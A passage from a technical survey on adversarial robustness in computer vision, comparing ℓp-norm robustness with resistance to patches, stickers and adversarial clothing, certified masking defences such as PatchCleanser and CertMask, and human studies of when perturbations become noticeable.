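A high rank is also weak evidence of how much robustness is possible. All ten ImageNet models were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, so the ranking includes no model trained specifically to resist ℓ1 attacks. Croce and Hein trained the XCiT-S12 that kept 2.7% accuracy at an ℓ1 budget of 255 on ℓ1 attacks for a single pass through the data, which raised that accuracy to 33.9%.

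### Architecture and training can matter as much as the norm

Singh and colleagues provide the best evidence on what makes ℓ∞ robustness carry over to other norms. They varied the stem, the first part of the network, which turns the image into features. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each one in a single step. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small, overlapping filters.

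The table shows robust accuracy first with a patch stem and then with a convolutional stem, after the same basic ℓ∞ training at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and its isotropic version processes image patches much as a transformer does. ViT-S is a small transformer.

| Architecture | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
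| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |

For ConvNeXt-T, the new convolutional stem more than doubled the ℓ1 score but barely changed the ℓ∞ score, so an ℓ∞ leaderboard would show the versions with and without it as nearly equal. On two larger transformers trained for 50 passes through the data, however, the stem slightly lowered ℓ1 robustness while raising ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness.

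Changing the training recipe can also raise robustness in one norm while lowering it in others. Adding heavy data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by about five points for ConvNeXt-T with either stem. Robust accuracy in ℓ1 and ℓ2 also rose by about five points with the convolutional stem, but fell by about four with the patch stem.

Differences between families of networks can be larger still. Singh and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-S, from the same earlier study, both trained for the same time with one-step ℓ∞ attacks. The two scored 35.5% and 36.6% under ℓ∞ attacks, but 3.9% and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks. Among Singh and colleagues' own largest models, a ConvNeXt led a transformer by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ but trailed it by about seven under ℓ2 and nine under ℓ1.

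Singh and colleagues call the effect of the stem an open question. One possible explanation is that the networks spread their sensitivity differently over the image, since an uneven gradient helps an ℓ1 attack but not an ℓ∞ one. For example, if two models with four inputs have gradients of (2, 2, 2, 2) and (5, 1, 1, 1), an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.8 on both. An ℓ1 attack of size 0.4 raises it by 0.8 on the first and by 2.0 on the second. Overlapping filters might even out such peaks because each pixel affects the network through several filters.

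Researchers could check this by computing the effective support of the gradients in networks that differ only in their stem. If the explanation is right, the convolutional stem should spread the gradient over more coordinates, and the networks with the largest increase should gain the most ℓ1 robustness. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the training norm would take a larger experiment on ImageNet. Researchers would train each of several architectures on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, using the same data and recipe, then attack the networks at a range of budgets in every norm.

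## Do norm tests predict resistance to patches, stickers and clothing?

A good ℓ∞ score is weak evidence that a model resists patches, stickers or patterned clothing. ℓ∞ training often helps against them, but sometimes it does nothing or makes the model worse, and it is hard to predict which from the ℓ∞ score.

### What a patch attacker may change

A patch attacker controls one region of the image completely and the rest of it not at all. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, write the altered image as:

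x′ = r × z + (1 − r) × x, multiplied coordinate by coordinate

The mask r is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and z is the new content, which can be anything. A full threat model also specifies the size and shape of the mask, who chooses its position, and whether the attacker can design a new patch for each image or needs a universal patch that works on many images.

A printed patch must also survive changes in how the camera sees it. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, use the standard approach, which is to minimise:

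the average, over images and random transformations A, of L(image with A(z) pasted on, target class)

Each transformation rotates and shifts the patch, so the attack favours content that works from many positions.

A 50×50 patch covers 5% of a 224×224 image. If it changes every coordinate it covers by 0.5, its ℓ∞ size is 0.5, about 32 times the usual ImageNet budget. Its ℓ2 size is 43, about 14 times the usual budget, and its ℓ1 size is 3,750, about 94 times. A model could therefore resist every perturbation within these budgets and still fail on every such patch.

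Only an ℓ0 guarantee applies directly to patches. A model that resists any change to 2,500 pixels must resist any 50×50 patch, but the scattered-pixel tests described earlier changed at most 200 pixels. A patch is also easier to optimise than scattered pixels, because once the attacker has fixed its position, projected gradient descent can adjust its content freely.

### Eyeglasses and stop signs

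*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) reports the first direct test of norm-based defences against such attacks on image classifiers. The researchers pasted the patterns onto digital images instead of printing them, which makes the attacker's task easier.

In the first experiment, the attacker chose the pixels inside a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of a face photograph. An undefended model trained to recognise ten people got 98.9% of clean images right. The most robust ℓ∞-trained version got fewer than 70% of clean images right, and its accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks. With randomised smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

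The second experiment put small rectangular stickers on 40 images of stop signs. The table shows the best version of each defence. In the ℓ∞ row, training began with a small budget that doubled in stages to 16/255.

| Defence | No attack | Sticker attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| ℓ∞ training | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 62.5% |
| Training on rectangles | 100% | 90.5% |

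ℓ∞ training saved only seven more signs than no defence at all.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Training against norm-bounded perturbations might be too hard to yield a robust model, or it might succeed but prepare the model for the wrong attack. They tested their defended models with norm-bounded attacks. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, the best ℓ∞-trained face model kept 73.6% accuracy, while the undefended model fell to zero. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 3, the smoothed model kept 83.0% accuracy, compared with 3.2% for the undefended model. The defences worked against the attacks they were built for, which supports the second explanation.

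This comparison is inconclusive because an eyeglass attack and an ℓ∞ attack have no common scale of strength. The rectangle training is better evidence because the same networks became far more robust after training on perturbations that more closely resembled the attack.

To generate a training example, the method slides a grey rectangle over the image and finds the position that raises the loss most. It then runs projected gradient descent inside the rectangle. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 10 or 30 positions and tries the rectangle only at those. On stop signs, the faster version kept 84% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full search.

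The rectangles covered about 10% of each face image and 5% of each sign. The robustness carried over to eyeglass frames and sets of stickers, which are shaped differently, but it carried over less well to much larger areas. One rectangle-trained model kept 97.8% accuracy against a square universal patch covering 10% of a face image, but only 24.2% when the patch covered 25%.

The figures for universal patches are probably too high. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) points out that patches designed for a single image are stronger than the universal ones in this test.

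### Does a higher ℓ∞ score mean more resistance to patches?

The appendices to Wu and colleagues' paper contain enough results to compare rankings, although the paper doesn't include that comparison. The table shows the accuracy of their face models under an ℓ∞ attack and under a universal patch. Each defended model was trained with an ℓ∞ budget that increased gradually, and the first column gives the final budget.

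| Final training budget | ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 | Patch covering 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No ℓ∞ training | 0% | 41.2% |
| 4/255 | 46.6% | 45.4% |
| 8/255 | 69.4% | 29.2% |
| 16/255 | 73.6% | 34.4% |
| 32/255 | 63.8% | 40.5% |

Among the four defended models, the one with the lowest ℓ∞ score resists the patch best. The undefended model, which fails completely under the ℓ∞ attack, resists the patch better than three of the defended models.

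Their traffic-sign models show the opposite pattern, with the same four budgets ranking in the same order under the ℓ∞ attack and the 10% patch. Each comparison includes only four models, so the orders could easily change in a repeat. But a tester with only the ℓ∞ scores could not have known that they would predict patch resistance well for signs and poorly for faces.

ImageNet-Patch tests many more models, but with a weaker attack. Pintor and colleagues made ten 50×50-pixel patches that worked against three old undefended networks, then pasted them onto the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. They tested 127 models this way.

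Of the models reported in detail, three adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy, and three ordinary networks lost 20 to 28. Norm-based training therefore seems to help somewhat, though less than it does against the perturbations it was designed for. A model trained on far more images, without adversarial training, lost the least, falling from 83.8% to 77.4%.

None of these patches was made to fool the model under test, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case. The adversarially trained models may also have benefited from differing more from the three networks the patches were made to fool.

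### Patches and clothing against person detectors

Most recent work on patches concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. A detector may draw no box around an attacker who wears the right pattern. The usual score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. In the results below, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

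*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks. AdvPatch puts a square patch on each person. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern so that the attack works from every side, and AdvCaT does the same with camouflage colours. The clothing attacks were tested on computer-rendered people. The table shows AP for three detectors: Faster R-CNN and FCOS, which are convolutional, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer.

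| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ℓ∞ | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ℓ∞ | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | standard | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | ℓ∞ | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
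| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

ℓ∞ training raised Faster R-CNN's score against all three attacks, even though it had never included a patch or a texture. On FCOS it helped against clothing but cut the AdvPatch score almost in half. On DN-DETR it helped against the patch and did nothing against clothing. The training recipe matters too. A Faster R-CNN with a different form of ℓ∞ training scored 54.6 under AdvPatch, close to the 56.1 in the table, but only 1.4 under AdvTexture.

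Li and colleagues also tested ten defences designed for patches, which mostly try to find and remove the patch or suppress its effect inside the network. Under AdvTexture, none scored above 6.0, compared with 30.5 for ℓ∞ training. Under AdvPatch, two of them scored higher than the 56.1 from ℓ∞ training. Jedi, which masks regions with unusually high entropy, scored 64.4, and SAC, which uses a second network to outline the patch, scored 57.1. These two results contradict the paper's claim that ℓ∞ training beat all ten defences.

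PBCAT itself combines two kinds of perturbation during training. It places a patch at random on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds a faint ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image. Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes on Faster R-CNN:

| Training perturbation | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
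| Square patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patch and faint whole-image change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| The same, keeping only the most sensitive squares | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

(The last row describes the full method, but its AdvTexture score is 63.3 here and 60.2 in the main results. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

Training on square patches alone was no better than standard training, even against a square patch. Adding the faint ℓ∞ perturbation doubled the AdvPatch score, so it contributes a lot even though ℓ∞ training alone transfers unevenly. Li and colleagues suggest that it helps because it covers the whole object without hiding what the object is. When they enlarged the training patches instead, robustness to clothing fell.

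The clearest evidence that an ℓ∞ test misses these attacks comes from Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They tested an ℓ∞-trained Faster R-CNN that scored 96.0 on clean images. It still scored 93.3 and 94.4 under two imperceptible attacks, so it looked almost perfectly robust. Visible attacks lowered its score much further, to 55.5 with AdvPatch, 29.1 with AdvTexture, and 9.6 with a larger patch on a T-shirt.

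Zhang and colleagues then added a step that finds strong contrasts at several scales and blurs them before detection. This raised the score to 88.0 under AdvPatch, 70.1 under AdvTexture and 62.0 under the T-shirt attack. When the attacker kept the pattern's contrast low to avoid the blurring, the AdvPatch score fell to 58.8 for a detector with standard training, but only to 92.7 for one with ℓ∞ training. ℓ∞ training seems to be most useful here against the low-contrast patterns that the blurring misses.

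In their theoretical argument for this combination, they prove that a perturbation with small pixel changes has low contrast at every scale, then wrongly conclude that a low-contrast perturbation must have small pixel changes. A large patch of one flat colour can change every pixel it covers a lot and have no internal contrast. The measured results support the combination better than the proof does.

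### How well do patches work in realistic scenes?

All of these tests give the attacker a cleaner image than a camera would. A real patch must work despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, printing errors and sensor noise (*AdvScene*, 2026). *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin et al., 2023) measured how much this matters for traffic signs.

Researchers took 14,651 signs from street photographs and worked out how a flat patch would look on each. They estimated each sign's perspective from its outline, and its lighting by comparing its brightness and contrast with those of a reference sign. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. For comparison, they ran a conventional synthetic test, which pastes one standard picture of each sign onto varied backgrounds.

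The table shows how often the patch made a detector miss or misclassify a sign it had previously detected. Each range covers three detectors. The "patch-trained" detectors were adversarially trained on patches, so these results are not evidence about ℓ∞ training.

| Patch size | Standard, synthetic | Standard, realistic | Patch-trained, synthetic | Patch-trained, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
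| 10×10 inches | 57–89% | 28–39% | 23–73% | 0–13% |
| 10×20 inches | 73–91% | 38–56% | 34–82% | 0–35% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 96–100% | 82–86% | 53–99% | 4–64% |

The synthetic test overstated attack success in every case, and its results for different types of sign predicted the realistic results poorly. Lighting mattered most, and removing the lighting adjustment raised attack success by 23 points on one detector and 14 on another.

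Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. The results for small patches support this, but the largest patches still defeated standard detectors on more than four signs in five. The attack was also limited because one patch had to work on every sign of a given type. When the attacker could design a patch for each sign, success with the small patch on the patch-trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5% to 16%. The synthetic test was also easier for the attacker, since it used the same picture for every sign of a type.

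Printed patches give mixed results, perhaps because test conditions matter so much. In *ARMOR* (2026), a printed patch on a car roof was nearly as effective against an aerial detector as the digital version. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detector failed to find volunteers who wore printed patches. Its 24 cm patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film.

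In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of printed patch and found that the attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The detector's AP rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres.

### Can a defence remove the patch?

Zheng and colleagues introduced a common test for 11 patch defences, with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. None of the defences is ℓ∞ training, so the benchmark can't show whether norm scores predict patch resistance. It does show how much a defence's patch score depends on the choice of attack.

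Without a defence, the average AP for people under attack was 30.7. The three best defences raised it to about 76, but their results varied widely between attacks and detectors, and their lowest scores were 55.8, 46.9 and 41.0. One of the three, PAD, also needed about 32 seconds per image.

These averages come from patches that target the detector alone. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which target the defence as well, substantially weakened many of the defences. Li and colleagues used adaptive attacks throughout. NAPGuard, which uses a second detector trained to find patches, averaged 85.8 on Faster R-CNN in the first benchmark but scored 47.0 under AdvPatch in the second. LGS, which smooths areas of sharp variation, averaged 80.6 in the first and scored 24.1 in the second. The two studies differ in other ways, but the adaptive attacks are the most likely reason for such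 large gaps.

Patch defences can also overfit to the patches in their training data. SAC scored only 4.2 against one attack that was missing from its training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a wider range of patches, still without that attack, it scored 71.3. Another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 in the same test.

Patches that imitate natural images were the hardest to remove, and defences usually helped little against them. But these patches were also weaker attacks. With no defence, two of them left average precision (AP) at 71 and 73.

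### Certificates by masking

With a certified defence, the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's next pattern. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) broke two early patch defences with stronger attacks and then introduced the first certified one, which extends interval bound propagation to patches. Later methods rely on the simpler idea that a patch's content doesn't matter once the defender covers it completely.

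The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser, a leading method, tries many positions. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one will cover any patch of the assumed size, wherever it lies. He, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *DorPatch*, describe the procedure:

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, add every possible second mask to each masked image, and look for a first mask whose answer stays the same throughout.
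3. If there is none, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the model to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. If the first mask covers the patch, all the visible pixels come from the clean image, so the model answers correctly wherever the second mask goes. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks covers it and restores the correct answer. Only the correct answer can therefore stay the same under every second mask.

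The usual summary is certified accuracy, which *MRCert* (2026) defines as the share of clean test images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies. With a ViT on ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 84.8% accuracy for the same ViT without attack or defence.

The share of images PatchCleanser can certify depends heavily on how well the model classifies masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images on two ordinary networks. Training the networks on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%. The ordinary networks had low rates because they misclassified too many masked signs, even though their accuracy stayed above 70% against actual patches.

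Two rounds of masking are also slow. The traffic-sign defence classified each image 666 times, once for each of 36 masks and once for each pair of masks. CertMask uses a single round, in which at least k masks cover each possible patch position. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for CertMask in the ImageNet test where PatchCleanser reached 62.1%.

One round doesn't necessarily mean fewer passes. For a 224×224 image and a patch covering 3% of it, their formula gives 1,080 masks with k = 6 and 196 with k = 1.

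The higher figure also needs some caution because the published voting rule seems to have a gap. If the masked images produce different answers and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. This is meant to pick out the correct answer when only the k masks covering the patch produce it. But a patch that fools the model under exactly k of the other masks could make the wrong class the one that appears k times, and a certificate has to hold for that patch too.

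Both methods assume that the patch is a single region small enough for one mask to cover. A larger mask could cover a larger patch, but it would also hide more of the object and lower accuracy on clean images. He et al. violated the single-region assumption by spreading the change over separate regions. Ordinary scattered stickers failed because the masks disrupted them, but patterns designed to keep working when partly hidden fooled PatchCleanser, and some of the misclassified images received its certificate. PatchCleanser's proof remains valid for a single region, but a user who sees a certificate can't tell whether the attacker used only one.

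## Does a small norm mean that people will not notice the change?

Patches exceed the usual norm budgets, and most are easy to see. Researchers chose those budgets with the opposite case in mind, a change that nobody notices. The argument for them has three premises:

1. If a perturbation has a small norm, people don't notice it.
2. If people don't notice a change, the correct answer stays the same.
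3. If the correct answer stays the same but the model's answer changes, the model has made an error.

The second premise is almost true by definition, because the correct answer is what people see in the picture. The first is a claim about human vision that few researchers have checked. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of those 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

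Even the first argument for ℓ∞ relied on how digital devices record images rather than on human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that these devices round brightness to fixed steps and so ignore smaller changes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice of norm reasonable but arbitrary. The argument also justifies only changes smaller than one step, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes of up to eight steps.

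### Changes that people miss and norms count as large

A change can have a large norm and still go unnoticed. Suppose a 32×32 RGB image is black on the left and white on the right. Few people would notice if it shifted one pixel to the right, but the shift turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black. That change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, an ℓ2 size of 9.8 and an ℓ1 size of 96, which are about 32, 20 and 8 times the usual budgets.

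A slight shift or rotation of a photograph can also produce a large ℓp distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32×32 photographs that fooled a model after a slight shift or rotation. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates had changed, at least one by 0.87 or more, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.8. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* notes that ℓ∞-trained models are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

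Some patches are also hard to see. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared patched images with the originals. They identified the patched image 94.5% of the time for an ordinary patch attack, but only 4.2% for patches designed to blend in.

Other attacks that don't limit the norm are easier to notice than their designers hoped. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six that recolour an image or alter it with an image generator. In total, 346 people rated real and altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible only if the data showed that its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real photographs, and all six failed this test. However, the attacks targeted a network trained to resist ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, and subtler changes might have been enough to fool an undefended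 one.

### At what size do people notice?

Sen and colleagues tested the first premise directly by showing people three ImageNet photographs, each with ten different perturbations. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation gradually and stopped when the picture first looked different. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If noticing depended on a particular norm, people would have stopped at the same size in that norm for every perturbation of a photograph.

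The table gives the median change per coordinate at that point, in steps of 1/255.

| Photograph | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 random red values: 62 | 288 red values around the eyes: 37 |
| Panda | Red value of 288 random pixels: 57.5 | All three values of 96 random pixels: 31 |
| Cat | 8×12 block: 35 | 101×101 block: 12 |
| Panda | 101×101 block: 6 | Whole image: 9.5 |

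In each of the first two rows, both perturbations change 288 coordinates by equal amounts, so at equal strength they have the same size in every norm. People noticed one much sooner, and no norm can explain this because norms don't depend on where a change lies, whereas people look at the eyes. In the last row, people noticed a change to the whole panda later than a change to its centre. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the central block stood out against the black-and-white fur.

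The pattern of a dense perturbation also matters. On a photograph of a macaw, people noticed a projected gradient descent pattern at about a quarter of the ℓ2 size at which they noticed a regular change to the whole image. The root-mean-square changes over all coordinates were about 2 and 8.5 steps, respectively. Even the best single norm, p = 3, fitted poorly. Participants could flip back to the original, which someone inspecting images in practice usually can't do.

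Newer studies tested the usual ℓ∞ budgets and got very different results. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, 1/255, but spotted most changes of 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, and more than 80% of changes of 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that people shown photographs of faces did no better than chance at 4/255 but were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255.

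Detection was much lower in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which tested an attack on vision-language models. People flagged 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. One likely reason Redgrave and Czajka found higher detection is that they showed each participant five versions of the same photograph, from clean to 8/255, which makes differences easier to learn.

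Visibility also depends on the attack, even when the budget is the same. In a second experiment at 16/255, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. All 40 images were altered and everyone had to pick half, so these figures compare the attacks but don't measure how visible any of them is.

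### Changes that alter the correct answer

A robustness test can still be valid when people can see the perturbation. The test has to assume only that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct answer, which is a weaker assumption than that people won't notice the change. A stop sign under visible noise is still a stop sign, so a model that classifies it as something else is wrong.

Sharif and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 399 people to name the digit or object in small images. One group saw unaltered images and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well as the model. The table shows how often each group gave the original label.

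| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ℓ0 of 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The norm therefore doesn't determine whether the original label still applies. But the CIFAR-10 changes were 12 times the usual ℓ2 budget and about three times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so they don't show that the usual budgets are too big.

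In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits within ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4, which researchers had used to test real defences. Their program searches for the most similar example of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moves every pixel's value towards that example as far as the limit allows. Forty people labelled the results. The program's edits changed the label people gave for 21% of digits at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When a member of the team edited digits by hand at 0.4, the label changed for 88%.

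Some of these rates depend on how the researchers counted. The paper reports that an ℓ0 version succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, where success means that at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. It also lists 34 digits that kept their label and 18 without agreement, for a total of 107. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports 48 successes in its text, which brings the total to 100, and only 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3. The higher figures probably count every digit whose most common label changed.

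When a perturbation within the norm bound changes what a person sees in an image, a model that keeps its original answer passes the test but is wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding makes the classifier robust in the ℓ∞ norm, but it also erases grey strokes that people use to read a digit. Adding strokes with a grey value of 0.4 can turn a 1 into a 4 for a person, while the classifier still answers 1.

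Even a model with a robustness certificate can keep the original label when people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by their program, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct under every allowed change.

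Robust training made networks less likely to match people's labels when a perturbation had changed the digit. Among the digits that people labeled differently after a perturbation of size 0.3, an undefended network matched the new label on 33% and an ℓ∞-trained network on none. Models trained with larger perturbation budgets matched people's labels less often.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, had favoured ℓ∞ because it separates real digits well. Leaving out the 1s, the closest pair of different digits in ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, and even they had a pixel that differed by 0.996. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is far too small to turn one of these real digits into the other. But the edited digits show that an attacker doesn't need to produce another real digit, because people already read some of the images in between differently.

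In photographs, there is a wider gap between the usual norm budget and the change needed to replace an object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, about six times the usual ImageNet budget of 3. With a budget of 3, an attacker could change only about 12 pixels by half the brightness range, too few to replace most objects.

A better distance might solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. But alignment is a much stronger condition than a robustness test needs. It requires any two cats to be closer to each other than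 either is to any dog, while a test requires only that a small region around each image contain no other class.

### How high can a CIFAR-10 score go?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this weaker requirement at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They took the 2,629 test images that their leading CIFAR-10 network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence. The three team members then labelled the clean versions.

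An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, most people chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team's projections of training with unlimited computing power and ideal data also levelled off near 90%. The match may be partly luck, since one figure is extrapolated from training runs and the other depends on three colleagues' judgments of thumbnails.

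About a third of the missing 9.5 points comes from errors people made even without the attack. On these 2,629 images, their accuracy was about 64% after the attack and roughly 25 points higher before it, so they were already wrong on more than a tenth of the clean versions.

A network could still score above 90% by giving the original label even where people see something else, as the certified digit classifier did. A CIFAR-10 score well above 90% at this budget would therefore be a reason to check whether the network ignores changes that matter.

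### Distances learned from human judgements

Researchers have tried to replace norms with distances that match what people see. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a neural network and compares the resulting signals at several layers. Its designers weighted these differences to match people's judgements about which of two altered images looks closer to an original. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) compares texture, measured by the average strength of each signal, separately from structure, measured by the signal's layout. Two patches of grass can therefore count as similar even if the blades don't line up.

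*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS for adversarial training. The training formula stays the same, but the attack can use any image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. It still follows the gradient, but uses LPIPS instead of a norm to bring the image back within the limit. The paper reports that this set of images closely approximates the changes people can't see, and that the resulting defence also works against kinds of attack not used in training.

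LPIPS and DISTS are also neural networks, so they may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds that changes people can't see often reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. *R-LPIPS* (2023) finds the same weakness in LPIPS and proposes a more robust version.

Sen and colleagues had found a related problem with a simpler distance based on a network's last hidden layer. On the macaw image, people first noticed random red dots at a network distance of 1.8, but a projected gradient descent pattern only at 13.6. The attack targeted that same network, so it changed the network's activations far more than it changed what people saw. The LPIPS and DISTS scores of Shirian and colleagues' capped ℓ1 attacks may be misleading in a similar way.

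People can also judge the size of a change directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants guided an attack by picking the five variants closest to the original in each round. On average, their picks differed from an ℓ1 ranking by more than one image. Using human judgment avoids relying on a faulty distance formula, but it is far too slow for a benchmark of 10,000 images.

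### Norm bounds as a minimum requirement

Defenders of norm tests can accept most of this evidence, because they see a norm ball as a precise set of changes that any good classifier should withstand, not as a model of human sight. This precision lets researchers compare defences and prove guarantees. Jacobsen and colleagues, who are among the critics, agree that ℓp robustness is "a useful benchmark task".

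If robustness within the ball is only a minimum requirement, the shifted and rotated images are not an objection to it, because a minimum requirement doesn't have to include every harmless change. Whether people notice the change is also irrelevant to this requirement, and to attackers who have no need to hide. But the requirement still assumes that the label stays the same throughout the ball, which is false for many digits at 0.4 and for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Using smaller budgets or removing the invalid images would reduce this problem.

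When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stayed at about 17 points, so most of the network's shortfall at 8/255 comes from images that people can still recognise.

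## What do attackers outside the laboratory do?

The attackers in published field studies mostly make obvious changes, such as covering part of a picture, rotating it, adding heavy noise or deleting a logo. Most of these changes exceed the usual norm budgets many times over, so a standard norm test does not include them. None of the studies confirmed a real attack that used a faint, optimised perturbation, although the way they collected cases could have missed some.

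### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by the constraints on what they submit:

| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
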